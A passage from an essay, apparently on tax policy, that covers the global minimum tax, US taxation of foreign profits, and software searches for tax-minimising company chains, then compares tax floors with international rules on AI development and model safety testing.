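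The justification is that the United States already taxes its companies' foreign profits. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put that tax at 14 per cent or more, against 21 per cent on domestic profits. Before 2018, the rates were in effect zero and 35 per cent. Shifting $100 million out of the United States therefore saved $35 million in tax then and saves about $7 million now, which probably explains much of the decline among American groups.

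The American tax applies to a group's foreign income mostly as a whole, while the global minimum applies to each country separately. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28 per cent and $100 million in a haven with no tax and no top-up of its own. Its average rate is 14 per cent, so it might owe the United States little or nothing more. A German group in the same position would owe up to $15 million on its profit in the haven. American groups therefore have a reason to look for havens that don't collect a top-up, and other groups have a reason to want an American parent. Armitage and Perez write that the arrangement "allows and perhaps encourages" companies to locate in the United States.

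The minimum tax may also weaken other defences, such as the EU's duty to report cross-border schemes. The Commission wants to exempt large groups from this duty, but Pinner (2026), in *EU Tax Reporting Break Would Send 'Worst Signal,' Panel Told*, reports that the lawmaker leading the committee's work on the proposal opposes the exemption. American enforcement is shrinking too. Armitage and Perez report that the IRS lost 27 per cent of its staff between January and December 2025, and they expect it to put less emphasis on the prices that companies in the same group charge each other.

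### What a floor does to a search

A group choosing among 150 countries can place a chain of three companies in about 3.4 million ways (150 × 150 × 150), and a chain of four in about 506 million, if it can use a country more than once. Order matters because a royalty paid from Ireland to the Netherlands may be taxed differently from one paid the other way. Advisers have usually compared a few familiar countries, but a program with a table of tax rates and treaty terms could quickly calculate the tax on all 3.4 million three-company chains. Lawyers would then need to check only the best few, though some of these would probably rank high only because of errors in the table.

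If 30 of the 150 countries taxed profits at less than 15 per cent, about 1.6 million of the chains would include at least one of them. Without a floor, the group gains from finding the chain that leaves the most profit at the lowest rate. If every country enforced a 15 per cent floor, profit in all 30 would be taxed at about that rate, and a group that already had a simple subsidiary in one of them would gain almost nothing from comparing the other chains. The floor works without anyone having to identify a scheme, so it is equally effective against new schemes found by software.

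The search would still be worthwhile for whatever the floor leaves out, such as groups with revenue below €750 million, refundable credits and taxes on payments between countries. A group with revenue of €800 million might sell or spin off a business to get below the revenue threshold. Under the American arrangement, the parent's location also matters.

Countries that profit from these gaps have good reason to preserve them. Ireland closed the Double Irish only under international pressure, and replaced it with incentives that raised its revenue. The United States could also have closed it by changing its own rules, but a 1997 US regulation had made profit shifting easier, and foreign governments bore much of the loss at the time. A minimum tax gives a small haven less reason to preserve such gaps, because the haven can collect the tax itself, but it doesn't have this effect on a large country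 that can threaten retaliation on behalf of its own companies.

### Activities other than tax

The minimum tax depends on one government being able to collect tax that another has left uncollected. In most other areas of regulation, a second government can't make up for the first one's inaction. If a country lets a factory poison a river, no other country can undo the damage by charging the factory's owner later. The nearest equivalent is a charge at the border. Since 2026, the EU has charged importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them. This protects the EU's own rules, but it doesn't affect goods that producers sell elsewhere.

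Physical activities are also harder to move than profits. A company can transfer a patent to Bermuda by signing a contract, but to move steel production it has to build a new steelworks and find people to run it. Fewer companies therefore take advantage of gaps between countries' safety or pollution laws than of gaps between their tax laws, and they do so more slowly.

AI development is harder to move abroad than profits but easier to move than a factory. Training an advanced model takes a very large data centre, scarce chips and specialised staff, which few countries have. An agreement among those few could therefore cover most AI development, whereas a tax agreement has to deal with any country, however small, that can register a company. But a developer can rent computers in another country much faster than it could build a factory there, and anyone who has a copy of a finished model can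 send it abroad within hours.

Countries could ban the use of models trained under weaker rules. The lapsed 2024 Senate bill would have covered foreign models in this way, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell there. This works against developers that need those customers, but it does little about models that a company uses only internally or publishes for anyone to download. A second country also cannot make up for a missing safety test as it can for a missing tax, because a $12 million top-up is worth nearly as much a year late, while a test is of little use after a dangerous model has spread.

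The incentives also differ. Bermuda gains revenue by joining the tax floor, but a country that held its AI companies to a common safety standard might fear losing a commercial or military lead to a country that did not. It would need another reason to agree, such as access to a large market or a belief that the risks would reach its own people no matter where a developer trained the model.
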